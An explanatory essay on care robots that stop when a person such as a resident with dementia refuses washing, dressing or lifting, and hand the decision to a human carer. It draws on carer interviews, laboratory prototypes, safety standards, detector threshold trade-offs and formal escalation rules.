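# Care robots that stop at a refusal and hand the decision to a human carer

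## What it means to hand a refused care task back to a human

Care robots are machines that help look after people who are old, ill or disabled. Many only talk, remind, carry things or keep watch. A smaller group, most of them still in laboratories, would touch the body to wash people, dress them, lift them out of bed or give them their tablets. People sometimes refuse this kind of care, and those with dementia may be unable to say why. Some robots are designed to stop when someone refuses and pass the decision to a human carer. Defenders of this design say it keeps a person answerable for what happens to someone else's body. Critics say it shifts the use of force from the robot to a care worker who already has too much to do. Hardly any robots of this kind work in ordinary care homes, so the evidence on both sides comes from prototypes, interviews, experiments on moral judgment, research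 on human carers, and formal models.

### Mrs Ward at 3 a.m.

In an invented case, Mrs Ward is 84, has dementia and lives in a care home. At three in the morning she is wet, and a robot begins to wash and change her, as her care plan requires. She pushes its arm away. One worker is on duty for 30 residents.

The wash is now a contested care task, meaning a physical or medical task that the carer or the care plan calls for and the person resists or refuses. Resistance here means any word, movement or sign by which a person objects to care, so her push counts, as would a "no", a turned face or a stiffened leg. The definition includes people who lack the legal capacity to refuse a wash, because they can still object to it as plainly as anyone else.

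A robot strong enough to turn Mrs Ward over could ignore her refusal and have her dry in a few minutes. That would be coercion, which means getting care done against a person's resistance by force, restraint or threat, and nobody else would know about it at the time.

The robot could instead coax her by drawing the arm back, explaining what it is doing, offering a warm cloth and trying again in a minute. Human carers often do this. But coaxing only works if she eventually agrees, and by the fifth attempt it is hard to tell from pressure. The robot could also give up, record a refusal and leave. Her refusal would then stand, but she would lie in a wet bed until someone else came.

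The robot's remaining option is to stop the task and call someone. The stop is a *pause*, which lasts until someone entitled to do so allows the robot to resume. The call, including the information sent with it, is the *escalation*, and whoever receives it is the *responder*. For Mrs Ward, the responder is the one night worker; elsewhere it might be a nurse, a daughter or a remote operator.

The robot must both pause and call a carer. If it only pauses, nobody knows that the task is unfinished, and calling while it carries on washing reports the refusal without acting on it. The robot must also stay paused. If it restarts by itself after ninety seconds because Mrs Ward has gone quiet, it has only waited for her to stop objecting. She may change her mind and tell it to carry on, but the definition leaves the designer to decide whether she is entitled to end the pause. The definition also doesn't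 rule out coaxing her first and calling a carer afterwards.

### Returning the decision and returning the task

The responder can answer in two ways. The first is a *decision return*, in which the human decides whether to go on and the robot carries out the decision. Suppose the night worker is at the far end of the building. He reads the message on his phone and replies that the robot should leave Mrs Ward and try again at half past three. This would still be a decision return if he replied "go on", because the robot would be holding Mrs Ward on his decision.

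In a *task return*, the human carer takes over both the decision and the care. If a resident refuses to let the robot wash her, for example, the carer stops what he is doing, walks to her room, and either washes her or decides not to.

The phrase "human in the loop" covers both decision returns and task returns, which hides the differences between them. A decision return may take the worker only a minute, but he decides about a woman he cannot see, using whatever the robot sent him. In a task return, he has to walk to her room and wash her himself, so the robot saves no labour on that visit. But he can see her face and hear what she says, and he may find out that the water was cold. If anybody ends up using force, the robot does so on a human's order in a decision return, while the worker does so himself in a task return. In a mixed case, the worker comes to the room, settles her and lets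 the robot finish. This is a decision return made in person, and probably a better informed one.

Two other events look like a refusal from outside, because the robot stops and a human comes. One is the emergency stop, which halts the motors when a physical measurement goes outside its limits. AIREC, a humanoid robot built for lifting and carrying people, has several. *Into My Arms* (Miller, Almheiri and colleagues, 2026) describes one that triggers when a measure of the robot's balance leaves a square 12 centimetres across, and others that trigger when commanded torques or errors in joint position exceed their rated limits. The torque and position stops triggered often while AIREC was lowering a mannequin into a wheelchair. These stops don't depend on anyone's wishes, and even a load such as a sack of rice could trigger them.

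If Mrs Ward's push accidentally tripped a torque limit, the robot would stand still, just as it does when it pauses for a refusal. But the log would show a torque fault, and whoever cleared the fault could restart the wash without learning that she had objected.

The other lookalike is a request for technical help. A robot that has lost its grip on the sheet needs a human to sort out *how* to do the job. A care worker whose views appear in Stegner and Mutlu's *Designing for Caregiving* (2022) had this sort of thing in mind when she imagined a robot malfunctioning: the carer would stop it and show it the correct way. When Mrs Ward pushes the arm away, the robot may be perfectly able to finish. What remains open is *whether* it should, and a demonstration of better technique does not answer that. (It may help, naturally, if the technique was what she objected to.)

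### What carers, families and residents have asked for

Much of the case for having the robot stop and call a carer rests on what people in care work say they would want. These studies used interviews and observation, mostly about robots the participants had never used.

Stegner and Mutlu did their fieldwork in August and September 2021 in one senior living community in the Midwestern United States, with 85 flats for independent living and 60 for assisted living, where residents need more help. Seven carers took part in eight observations of whole or partial shifts and five interviews. In the interviews, carers sketched the robot they would like and then looked at pictures of existing ones. All but one of the carers thought the robot should follow a hierarchy of authority.

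Stegner and Mutlu drew from this a guideline they call "control hierarchy", under which the robot reports to the caregiver and clears residents' requests with the caregiver before acting on them. In their main example, a diabetic resident asks for sweets, and the robot tells her it has to check with the caregiver, then does so. They also mention that it may not be safe to let a resident who hesitates to take medication override the caregiver's instruction.

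A second guideline, on social awareness, is closer to Mrs Ward's case. If a robot brings a snack and finds the resident confused by it and feeling unsafe, it should alert the caregiver that the resident needs a human, not just leave the snack. In a companion sketch, the robot comes to help with a task and the resident is upset. The carer gets a notification and goes to comfort her, while the robot moves on to other jobs. That is close to a task return, but it was not quite what every carer had asked for. One wanted the robot to calm an upset resident itself before helping her, which is coaxing. Another could not imagine a robot giving comfort, since it "doesn't have a beating heart".

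The control hierarchy puts the caregiver above the resident, which affects requests and refusals differently. If a resident asks for sweets and the carer never answers, the resident goes without. Mrs Ward, however, is asking the robot to stop washing her. Read strictly, a rule that the robot must clear her requests with the carer before acting on them would have it keep washing her while it waits for permission to stop. Stegner and Mutlu do not propose this, and their snack example suggests the opposite. Still, the hierarchy does not by itself make the robot pause. The designer has to add a separate rule that a refusal takes effect at once, and the hierarchy then determines only who decides what happens next.

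Handing a refusal to a human also makes asking for consent awkward. The carers asked residents' permission even for things the residents could not opt out of, and Stegner and Mutlu want robots to do the same because it involves residents in their own care. This is ordinary courtesy from a human carer, but if a robot asks, hears "no" and then calls a carer for permission to go ahead, the resident may reasonably wonder why it asked.

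Stegner and Mutlu also suggest that the robot could ask the carer how to handle similar requests in future, so that it needs to ask less often. This seems harmless when someone asks for sweets. But if someone refuses a wash on Tuesday, the carer's answer about that wash and the person's mood that day would determine what the robot does on Friday, without any human deciding about Friday's wash. They recognise part of this problem, saying that safety-related tasks might have to stay inflexible while the robot adapts to preferences.

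The study is good evidence of what a handful of carers want from a robot, but weak evidence of how a robot should treat a resident, because no residents or relatives were interviewed. Unsurprisingly, the carers put themselves at the top. The observations may be more informative than the carers' stated wishes. The assisted living section had at least one carer for every ten residents, slightly better than is typical in the sector, yet carers often stopped halfway through helping one resident to attend to another, and residents often waited. A robot's call would be one more demand on carers who are already interrupted often, and Mrs Ward's night worker has three times as many people to look after.

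Carers' time comes up again in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (Akinrintoyo and Salomons, 2026), which is based on 14 interviews with four family carers, three professional carers and seven practitioners, including nurses, mental health workers and an occupational therapist. They discussed a talking home robot that would notice when a person with dementia had lost track of the time or place and gently reorient them. The robot would not wash or lift anybody, so the results apply to contested care tasks only by analogy.

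Ten of the 14 wanted a carer involved in some situations, such as a risk to safety or real uncertainty about what was happening. Six clearly preferred a prompt, direct notification, and one family carer wanted a phone call because the matter might be urgent. But seven said a carer's tolerance for a system strongly influences whether people adopt, keep or abandon it, and Akinrintoyo and Salomons conclude that the robot must not add to the carer's burden. One mental health practitioner said, "The carer is rather busy." Another thought it would be much better for everyone if the robot could get the person back to bed without disturbing the carer.

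This group wants the robot to call a carer, but only rarely and when it matters. The robot therefore has to decide which refusals warrant a call, and Mrs Ward's push is a hard case. It is not an emergency, so a robot built to spare the carer would coax her for as long as it could. Coaxing also has risks. A professional carer in the study warned that trying to reorient residents can overwhelm them and make their behaviour more challenging. Several participants said they had chosen, from experience, not to correct a confused person.

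Neither of these studies asked the people affected. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) did, in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, and got a noticeably different answer. They held interviews and two focus groups in a nursing home with five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. They considered a robot that would find a resident, remind her of a therapy appointment and walk her there. One relative said that it "should motivate but not decide," and every group said that if the resident refused to go, the decision was hers.

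Everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate the resident before accepting her refusal, and one therapist said that staff always try at least twice. Therapists also wanted a notification when someone refused, so that they could step in if necessary. This escalation is much like the one in Stegner and Mutlu's guidelines, but the two studies differ in how they treat the refusal until a carer responds. In the nursing home, a refusal counts as the resident's decision, which staff may try to change, whereas under the control hierarchy, what the resident wants is an input to the carer's decision.

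The task probably explains much of this difference. Missing a therapy session does little harm that day, and a robot that can only talk and walk alongside cannot force anyone. But a caregiver told Zhong and Schmiedel that "safety comes first" when residents might fall while walking back from therapy alone. They cite earlier focus groups, run to test an ethical framework by Tom Sorell and Heather Draper, in which older people and carers likewise ranked autonomy highest except where safety was at risk. Mrs Ward's case lies between the two, because a wet bed is worse than a missed session but does harm more slowly than a fall. Nobody in these studies was asked about anything like it.

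### How far physical care robots had come by late 2026

The robot in Mrs Ward's room does not exist yet. Japan has pushed care robotics harder than most countries, and in late 2025 its health ministry (厚生労働省) asked care providers which devices they had. The ministry's summary, *介護現場における生産性の向上等を通じた働きやすい職場環境づくりに資する調査研究事業* (2026), covers 2,565 residential and overnight facilities. Of these, 47.2% had monitoring devices, up from 30.0% in fiscal 2022, while 26.2% had bathing aids, 15.8% had transfer aids and 2.2% had toileting aids. The ministry defines transfer aids as equipment that helps a human helper lift, some of it worn on the helper's body. A refusal needs no escalation with such a device, because the person who would answer the call is already holding the resident.

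The first robots that moved people also relied on a carer being present. Miller and colleagues list three Japanese machines from 2006 to 2015, RI-MAN, RIBA and TWENDY-ONE, which transferred people between bed and chair while a carer did key parts of the job, such as lifting the legs. Handing a task back becomes a problem only once the carer has left the room.

In November 2026 Miller and colleagues reported what they believe to be the first transfer of a medical mannequin from bed to wheelchair by a humanoid robot, AIREC, without human intervention during the run. They trained the control policy in simulation by reinforcement learning, a method in which software tries out movements and keeps those that earn a reward. They then replayed the movements on the real robot at a third of the original speed. The replay was open-loop, meaning the robot did not adjust its movements to what was happening.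 The mannequin was 155 centimetres tall and weighed 15 kilograms, and its wrists and knees were loosely wrapped together to simplify the task. Some attempts failed. Miller and colleagues say the result shows that the movement is physically possible but does not validate the full system on hardware.

AIREC is still far too weak to lift a living adult. It can carry about 35 kilograms. Holding a 50-kilogram person would take roughly 375 newton metres of torque at each shoulder, and its motors are rated at 220. Stronger motors exist, so strength looks like the easier problem. Finer handling is also unreliable. 快科技's *倒水手抖、拎不起水壶！日本护理机器人首测翻车* (2026), a short Chinese news item, describes the first on-site trial of another humanoid, the ZEALS D1, at a care facility in Tokyo. The robot handed objects over on spoken command, but its arm trembled and it repeatedly failed to pour from a glass jug. According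 to APPSO's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅，2030年还能换尿布，赛博养老有着落了？* (2026), the project behind AIREC aims to have a robot changing nappies by 2030, a task very similar to Mrs Ward's wash.

The AIREC team had an expert try to lift a mannequin by remote control, using a high-fidelity puppet of the robot. The expert could not do this reliably, because the mannequin slipped faster than a human operator could react. If that holds more generally, a remote responder can decide what to do about a refused lift but cannot take over the lifting, so handing back the task itself requires somebody in the building.

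In simulation, Miller and colleagues also applied random forces of 300 to 500 newtons to the modelled person's chest, to stand in for the spasms and tremors of people with motor impairments. The policy trained this way held the person tighter, with one hand over the shoulder and the body drawn in against the robot's torso. That is the right response to a spasm halfway between bed and chair, since the alternative is to drop someone, but it is the opposite of pausing. The policy's inputs cover the robot's joints and balance and the positions of a few points on the person's body. They include no speech, no facial expression and no sense of touch across the robot's skin, which Miller and colleagues leave to future work. With only those inputs, the policy treats a spasm and a refusal alike, as disturbances, and its training rewards completing the transfer despite them.

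## How a robot recognises resistance and what its pause does

A robot can pause for a refusal only if it detects one. Mrs Ward pushed the arm away, which is about as clear as a wordless refusal can be. Other people say no, go stiff, cry or turn their heads, and each of these signs can also mean something else.

### The signs and the sensors

To recognise a spoken refusal, the robot uses speech recognition to turn words into text, and a program sorts the text into commands such as "stop" or "slow down". The sorting is the least reliable step. Mrs Ward might say "get off", "it's cold" or "where's Margaret?", and only the first is plainly a refusal. She might also say "no" when the robot asks whether the water is too hot. A program that stops at every "no" would stop then unnecessarily, but waiting for the word "stop" would miss much of what confused people say.

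Force sensors in the robot's joints or wrist detect pushing and pulling. But washing and dressing involve constant contact, so the sensors register force the whole time. The robot has to subtract the force it expects its own movement and the weight of the person's limb to produce, and treat the rest as unexplained. That unexplained force could come from a push, a caught sleeve or a spasm. Touch-sensitive skin would help because it shows where the force lands on the robot, which could distinguish a hand pressing on the forearm from cloth tugging at the gripper. Laboratories have made such skins. *PrioriTouch* (2025), a paper on adapting a robot's whole-arm contact to the user's preferences, cites one called CushSense.

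Stiffening is harder to sense because nothing moves. The robot would have to shift the limb slightly, measure how much it resists, and compare that with the same limb's resistance on other days. The measurement means little without this comparison, since an arm may be stiff from cold, pain or spasticity (the muscle tightness that often follows a stroke).

A microphone and a camera can detect crying but not its cause. Mrs Ward may be crying because of the wash, or she may have been crying before the robot came in. Only the first is strictly resistance, but the robot should probably stop in both cases, since someone crying at three in the morning could use a human carer's help.

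A camera that tracks the head and limbs can detect a person turning away. But a dressing robot already tracks the limbs so that it can follow them. When someone draws her arm back, the camera records a new position for her wrist, and a controller built to complete the task will move towards it. The designer's code determines whether the robot treats her movement as a refusal or as an updated target.

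Recent research comes closer to measuring discomfort than refusal. *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (2026) examines how older adults respond to different kinds of touch from a humanoid robot that guides them on a walk, with measures including stress, trust and acceptance. Its review of earlier work found that studies of how older people perceive robots had mostly involved no physical interaction, with one exception, so even basic data on how older people react to a robot's touch are limited. A robot that learned how someone likes to be touched could still keep touching her when she wanted it to stop.

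### Why people say no, and what silence means

Even a refusal that the robot detects perfectly may be hard to interpret. Nordgren (2017), in *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, explains why people with dementia refuse ordinary care such as tablets, meals and showers. The paper is an ethical argument that draws on other people's studies. Some refusals come from the illness, because the person may not follow the question or may find "no" the easiest answer to most questions. Others come from how the carer behaved, such as talking too fast, speaking to the person like a small child or pushing too hard. People with dementia may also refuse for reasons anybody might have, such as a wish for privacy. A refusal may therefore be confused or fairly competent.

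People may also resist care because a robot is providing it. An unfamiliar machine can frighten them, they may not understand what a robot is, and some have always disliked gadgets. Mrs Ward's push could be a refusal of the wash, of the robot, or of being woken up. No force sensor can distinguish between these reasons, but each needs a different response. If she objects to the robot, a human could wash her straight away.

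Nordgren would accept the "no" by default, partly because the task can often wait, sometimes for days. Carers may try to change the person's mind when the task is essential for survival, health or hygiene, cannot wait any longer and has no alternative. They should first agree on this with close family. Nordgren lists eight methods, from mild to severe: fitting the information to the person, rephrasing the question, giving reasons, nudging (presenting the same choice more attractively), offering a reward, citing doctor's orders, deception (such as crushing pills into food), and coercion.

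Nordgren is stricter about technology, because most devices are useful extras that nobody's health depends on. With a robot, carers may use the four mildest methods and perhaps a reward or the doctor's authority. They should avoid deception and coercion, because more help from human carers is a better alternative.

This is a good argument for stopping and calling someone, particularly for a task return, but it depends heavily on the carer being there. If the care home bought the robot because it could not staff the night shift, and only the robot is free to do a wash that is essential for hygiene, the premise that robots are extras no longer holds. Nordgren's reasoning then gives no clear answer in Mrs Ward's case.

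Rephrasing, one of the mild methods, also looks less mild when a robot uses it. Nordgren's paper classes it as free of any pressure, which seems generous even for a human carer, since one of the paper's examples is "This is fine, isn't it?" A robot that asks a leading question and logs whatever follows as permission can record consent the person never gave, especially if it counts silence as a yes.

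If the robot draws back, waits, and reaches for Mrs Ward again, and this time she lies still, its camera and force sensors record the same thing whatever her reason. She may have changed her mind, or she may be frightened of a machine that came back after she pushed it, too tired to push again, or so used to other people washing her that she lies still out of habit.

Whether a person has agreed or given up shows mostly in what happened before and what she does with her body. If she pushed the robot's arm away and stays still when it returns, her stillness is poor evidence of agreement, because she has already objected. Active help, such as lifting her hand towards the sleeve, is far better evidence. Her silence is some evidence of agreement if she freely refuses things on other days, but very little if nobody has ever seen her refuse anything. A carer who knows her might recognise exhaustion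 at the end of a bad day, but a robot would need a long record of her days to do the same.

A person may say "yes" or "no" out of habit, which makes resistance harder to recognise. One participant in Akinrintoyo and Salomons's interviews thought a robot "should know if the person likes being told or asked". Silence after "I'm going to wash your arm now" may mean that someone who likes being told is comfortable, or that someone who expects to be asked is offended.

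A cautious designer could let the robot treat silence as permission to continue a task the person has been accepting, but never as permission to resume after a pause. This will occasionally leave someone half washed while the robot calls for help, even though they were happy for it to continue.

### A dressing robot that pauses when told to

*Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Rafiq, James and colleagues, 2025) describes a laboratory prototype with a working pause. A single robot arm pulls a jacket sleeve up a seated person's left arm, from wrist to elbow to shoulder. A camera tracks the person's pose, and sensors in the robot's arm measure force. The person communicates with the robot by typing to a chatbot, which sorts each message into one of a fixed set of intentions, such as pausing, being gentler or aborting.

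If the person being dressed types "pause", the robot stops moving and asks her to tell it when to resume. When she types "resume", it continues from where it stopped. She therefore decides when the pause ends. This is plainly right for an adult who has a weak arm but thinks clearly, and a carer doesn't need to be involved in whether she gets her jacket on. But Rafiq and colleagues describe no check on who is typing, so a hurried relative could resume the dressing just as easily.

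If the person receiving care complains of pain or gives a message such as "too tight", the robot pauses and asks whether it should continue more gently or abort. If the person chooses gentler, the robot slows down and asks whether that is better. If the pain persists beyond a set threshold, the robot aborts without waiting for a choice, tells the person that they seem to be in a lot of pain, and says it will call for assistance. Rafiq and colleagues do not specify who gets the call.

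In the trials, the robot aborted when the user asked it to slow down again and it was already at its minimum speed. This threshold depends on the robot's speed and doesn't really measure pain, so a person in agony and a person in mild discomfort go through the same steps unless one of them asks to abort. A slower pull is not always gentler, because it hurts for longer if the sleeve is too tight.

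The system has a separate rule for force, where it is most likely to mishandle a refusal. It treats anything up to 15 newtons as normal, 15 to 35 as a possible snag in the garment, and more than 35, roughly the weight of a 3.5-kilogram bag, as hazardous. Above 35 newtons, the robot pauses (within about five milliseconds in one logged trial), reports that it has detected a snag, and asks the user to help or abort. If she agrees to help, the arm goes slack so that she can free the cloth. In another version, the robot tries to free the garment itself by backing off and changing its path for up to 40 seconds before giving up.

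If the person wrenches her arm back, the robot stops, as it should, but then announces a snag. The version that recovers by itself backs off and tries again. In one logged trial with a real snag, the force passed 35 newtons four times in 27 seconds before the robot let go of the garment. Retrying is sensible when a cuff is caught, but if the person doesn't want the jacket, it would mean four attempts to dress her by force. A pull below 35 newtons would not stop the robot.

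Two healthy members of the research group tested the system in a laboratory at the University of Sheffield, putting the garment into the gripper themselves. The team staged the snags and simulated the pain. With the user helping, the system resolved 25 of 31 serious snags over 12 trials, and the user chose to abort at the other six snags. Working by itself, it resolved 20 of 23 over nine trials. In three pain trials, the robot aborted twice at the elbow and finished once, after the user confirmed that the slower speed was comfortable. In three further trials without any of these controls, the force rose to between 40 and 60 newtons and the user had to hit the emergency stop.

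These results show that the control logic works when the user understands it. The force limits come from sessions in which an occupational therapist pulled a sleeve onto seven healthy volunteers holding postures typical of stroke patients. Rafiq and colleagues expect to adjust the limits for older people and people who have had strokes.

As built, the system would not suit Mrs Ward. She would have to read a prompt, connect it with the pull on her arm, choose between two options and type the answer. The published examples of abort messages are "Stop the dressing", "Abort the task" and "End the process", which very few people would say in the middle of the night. If she typed nothing, she could stop the robot only by pulling harder than 35 newtons, which it would register as a snag. Rafiq and colleagues plan to replace typing with speech interpreted by a large language model. The robot could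 then understand "get off me", but hearing the question aloud would not much help someone who cannot follow it.

### Why a protective stop is not yet a pause

When a robot stops to avoid hurting someone, safety engineers call it a protective stop. ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots outside medicine, defines this as an "interruption of operation that allows an orderly cessation of motion for safeguarding purposes" (ISO, *Robots and robotic devices*, 2014). The robot typically makes one when a person or an obstacle enters a space around it. ISO's companion technical report on test methods (2020) includes a test of protective stopping distance for mobile robots that meet obstacles on the ground.

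A second edition of the standard will replace the 2014 text when it is published. The draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), widens the standard to service robots in general, drops the clauses on robots that carry people, and has sections on mental stress, autonomous decisions and restart interlocks, which keep a stopped machine from starting again by itself. ISO registered the final draft, also titled *Robotics*, for formal approval in July 2025.

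A robot that washes people needs a protective stop, but this stop responds to hazards rather than refusals. The 2014 edition defines a force limit as the most force the robot can exert without unacceptable risk. Mrs Ward's push may come nowhere near that limit, and a spoken "no" exerts no force. Both the 2014 edition and the 2024 draft define "allowed contact" as contact that the manufacturer permits, so an entire wash can count as allowed contact even while she is refusing it.

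Stopping the motion does not necessarily release her, either. A robot that freezes with its forearm across her chest is holding her down. A pause for a refusal should normally include letting go and backing off, as the dressing robot does when it aborts. But if she refuses halfway through a lift from bed to chair, the robot has to lower her onto the nearest safe surface first, even though she will experience those seconds as being moved against her will.

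A restart interlock would at least keep the robot still until someone reset it. But as with a tripped torque limit, whoever reset it might not know that the person receiving care had refused, or be entitled to decide what to do about the refusal.

(The 2024 draft does contain one definition in which the user's own strength matters. A "low-power wearable robot" is one that the wearer can overpower. With such a machine a person's refusal works mechanically, whether or not any sensor notices it. Unfortunately a robot that can turn an adult in bed needs to be stronger than that.)

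The standard is meant to prevent injuries, so none of this is a defect in it. But it would be wrong to present compliance with the standard as evidence that the robot respects a refusal.

### Missed refusals and false alarms

Any detector will miss some refusals and raise some false alarms, though the designer can to some extent choose which mistake is more common. In a hypothetical care home, robots carry out 800 care tasks and residents resist 100 of them. The detector catches 90% of the resisted tasks and wrongly flags 10% of the other 700, so the robots call a carer correctly 90 times and falsely 70 times, and miss 10 refusals. About 44% of the calls are false, even though the detector is right 90% of the time, because most tasks go smoothly. If residents resisted only 20 of the 800 tasks, the same detector would produce 18 correct calls and 78 false ones.

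The detector scores how likely the person is to be resisting and calls the carer when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more refusals but also raises more false alarms. The middle row of this table shows the detector just described, and the other two rows show the same machine at different settings. All three rows are invented examples.

| Threshold | Refusals caught | False alarms | Total calls | Missed refusals |
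|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 14 | 84 | 30 |
| Middle | 90 | 70 | 160 | 10 |
| Low | 98 | 210 | 308 | 2 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one catches 20 more refusals but adds 56 false alarms, or 2.8 for each extra refusal caught. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches only eight more and adds 140 false alarms, or 17.5 for each. The best threshold depends on how bad a missed refusal is compared with a false alarm. If one missed refusal is as bad as 20 false alarms, the low threshold is the best of the three, and if it is as bad as five, the middle one is. In general, when one missed refusal is as bad as *k* false alarms, the robot should call a carer whenever the probability of resistance is above 1/(1 + *k*), which is a little under 5% for *k* = 20.

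A missed refusal harms the resident, who says no or pushes and finds that it makes no difference. A false alarm mainly affects the worker, who makes an unnecessary trip, and then whichever resident the worker left to answer the call. The resident being washed is also left half washed for no reason. If false alarms are frequent, staff may take calls less seriously, which matters most at night.

In washing, dressing and lifting, missing a refusal is much worse than calling a carer needlessly, because the robot has handled someone's body against their resistance. When a robot brings a cup of tea, missing a refusal is probably the less serious error, since unwanted tea does little harm and a needless call wastes a carer's time. It would therefore be a mistake to use the same threshold for all tasks.

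Another reason to lean towards calling a carer is that staff notice false alarms and complain about them, while the log records a missed refusal as a completed wash. A manufacturer that tunes its detector on complaints will hear about the 70 false alarms but not the 10 missed refusals, and will keep raising the threshold.

Missed refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly across residents. Suppose 80 of 100 refusals come from residents who shout or push hard, and the robot detects 79 of them. The other 20 come from frail, quiet residents, and it detects 11. The overall detection rate is 90%, but the rate for the frail, quiet residents is only 55%. Manufacturers should report the rate for each group and include people who can barely push in their tests.

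The robot could avoid some of the trade-off by deciding separately whether to stop and whether to call a carer. It could stop at the low threshold, let go, ask the person whether to carry on, and call a carer unless the person clearly agrees. In the example, the robot would stop 308 times. If residents tell it to carry on after 140 of the 210 needless stops, 168 calls remain. That is eight more than at the middle threshold, and all eight are for refusals that the robot would miss at that threshold. This assumes that nobody who was resisting says "yes" out of fear or habit. Asking also doesn't help with residents who cannot answer, so every needless stop during their care would still lead to a call.

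## Whom the robot calls, and whether the person can refuse the call

Once the robot has stopped washing Mrs Ward, it has to call somebody. The designer has to specify exactly which event triggers the call, who receives it, how soon it must go out and what would cancel it. Researchers have developed a notation for rules like these. Their evidence comes from formal models and laboratory prototypes, and their examples involve falls, fires and medicines rather than washing.

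### An escalation rule that a machine can follow

The notation is called SLEEC, short for the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms that its rules express. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) explains it using a prototype home robot from the ALMI project as an example. The robot helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook pasta, and it calls for help if the person falls or the smoke alarm sounds. The project team chose these two jobs with potential users and their carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona.

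A SLEEC rule begins with a trigger, an event the robot can detect, such as a person lying on the floor. The designer can add a guard, a condition that must also hold before the rule applies. The next part is the response, which is what the robot must do, usually with a deadline. The rule can end with "unless" clauses, each giving a condition under which the robot does something different or nothing at all.

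Two of ALMI's rules concern calls for help. In words, they are:

- **R2:** When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within two minutes.
- **R3:** When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within four minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call emergency support for four minutes.

A rule for Mrs Ward might be that when she resists a wash, the robot calls the night worker within one minute, unless she clearly agrees to carry on. To write a rule like this, the designer has to name the responder and set a time limit. The rule also shows that the robot must be able to detect both resistance and clear agreement.

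Vague conditions are a particular problem. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) discuss a rule that a robot should open the curtains on request unless the user is undressed, and should open them even then if she is highly distressed. They replace both conditions with scores. In their example, a person wearing one sock and a hat scores 0.23 for being dressed, below the user's chosen threshold of 0.8, so the robot treats her as undressed. The distress score combines heart rate, blood pressure and body temperature, adjusted for age.

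A designer could use a score like that to set a precise rule for calling a nurse sooner when a resident is very upset. But the rule could still be wrong, because Mrs Ward's pulse might be high from a fever or from struggling, and somebody frightened enough to lie still might score low.

### A fall, a fire and a refusal

ALMI's two rules can conflict, although each looks sensible by itself. Suppose the user falls at minute 0 and tells the robot not to call anyone. R3 then forbids a call until minute 4. But if the smoke alarm goes off at minute 1, R2 requires a call by minute 3.

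If the alarm sounds at minute 3 instead, R2's deadline is minute 5, so the robot can wait until the bar ends at minute 4 and still call in time. The rules conflict only if the alarm sounds in the first two minutes after the fall. More generally, if the bar lasts *b* minutes and the deadline is *d* minutes after the alarm, the rules conflict when the alarm sounds within *b* − *d* minutes of the fall. If the bar is shorter than the deadline, the robot can always call in time.

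These numbers follow Calinescu and colleagues' table of rules. In their text, the bar lasts three minutes and the conflict arises if the alarm sounds at any point during it. But with a three-minute bar, only an alarm in the first minute would cause the conflict. The rules conflict in both versions, so the slip does not affect the main finding.

Software can find such conflicts before anybody builds the robot. One tool translates the rules into a mathematical language for events and clock ticks, then searches each pair of rules for sequences in which obeying one makes it impossible to obey the other. This is useful because the ethicists, lawyers, carers and engineers who write the rules each tend to think about one kind of situation, and none of them may have imagined a fall and a fire happening together.

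Calinescu and colleagues suggest reducing the time that a refusal blocks a call to one minute. That works when the alarm follows the fall. But if the alarm comes first and the robot delays calling, a fall and a refusal 90 seconds after the alarm would still block the call until after the deadline. The robot should therefore call as soon as the alarm sounds.

The shorter bar also takes away three of the four minutes from someone who has fallen and wants no help, even when nothing is burning, as in the great majority of falls. Calinescu and colleagues also give the smoke alarm priority over the bar when they describe how the robot would run. That priority is enough to resolve the conflict, and it overrides the person's refusal only when there may be a fire. It is therefore unclear why the bar needs to be shorter, unless the designers thought four minutes was too long to leave someone on the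 floor.

The revised rule neither forbids nor requires the call after the minute is up, so a manufacturer could have its robot call at 61 seconds or never call, and comply either way.

A checker can also compare a robot's design with a rule. In an example from Calinescu and colleagues, the engineers have accidentally made the robot give priority to the job it is already doing. The user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients. The robot takes three minutes to abandon the ingredients, then two more to establish that the user agrees to a call and to make the call. R3 allows four minutes in total. The checker reports the whole sequence, so the engineers can see why the call was a minute late.

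### When a fallen person does not answer

A different tool, which checks whether all the rules together still let the robot do its job, detects another fault in R3. The rule treats anyone who does not assent as refusing. An unconscious person cannot assent, so R3 bars the call for the people who most need it.

Calinescu and colleagues fix this by applying the bar only if the person is responsive and has not assented. The robot then needs a new ability to check whether the person is responsive, which it might do by asking "Are you okay?" and using its sensors to detect a reply.

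The robot should not treat silence as a refusal of help when a person is lying on the floor, or as permission to resume after it has paused. In both cases, the cautious response is to call a human carer.

The fix doesn't go quite far enough, however. A person who groans, or who answers "where's Margaret?", is responsive and has not assented, so the robot may not call for a minute even though she has refused nothing. It would be better to bar the call only when the person actually refuses it. This brings back all the difficulties of recognising a refusal, but at least the robot would be looking for the right thing. (When Calinescu and colleagues describe the running robot, they leave out responsiveness again and have it hold back the call unless the person assents. This is presumably just shorthand, but a programmer who worked from that sentence would reintroduce the fault.)

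### Refusing the call itself

R3 has its "unless" clause because a person on the floor may not want anyone to come. She may want to get up by herself or dread another night in hospital. The robot is supposed to respect a refusal by calling a human, but the call can also override her wishes.

The same problem arises with wearable sensors. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) presents rules for a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's vital signs. If the patient asks to stop the monitoring while her health risk is high, one rule requires the system to notify a caregiver. If she also asks for privacy and does not consent to escalation, another rule blocks the notification. This is a formal model, not a trial with patients.

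Silva Junior and colleagues propose that the people concerned settle conflicts like this, either during design or while the system is running. This one has to be settled beforehand, because asking a caregiver whether to notify a caregiver would already notify them. The care home or Mrs Ward's family could decide, but ideally Mrs Ward would decide herself, on a day when she can discuss it.

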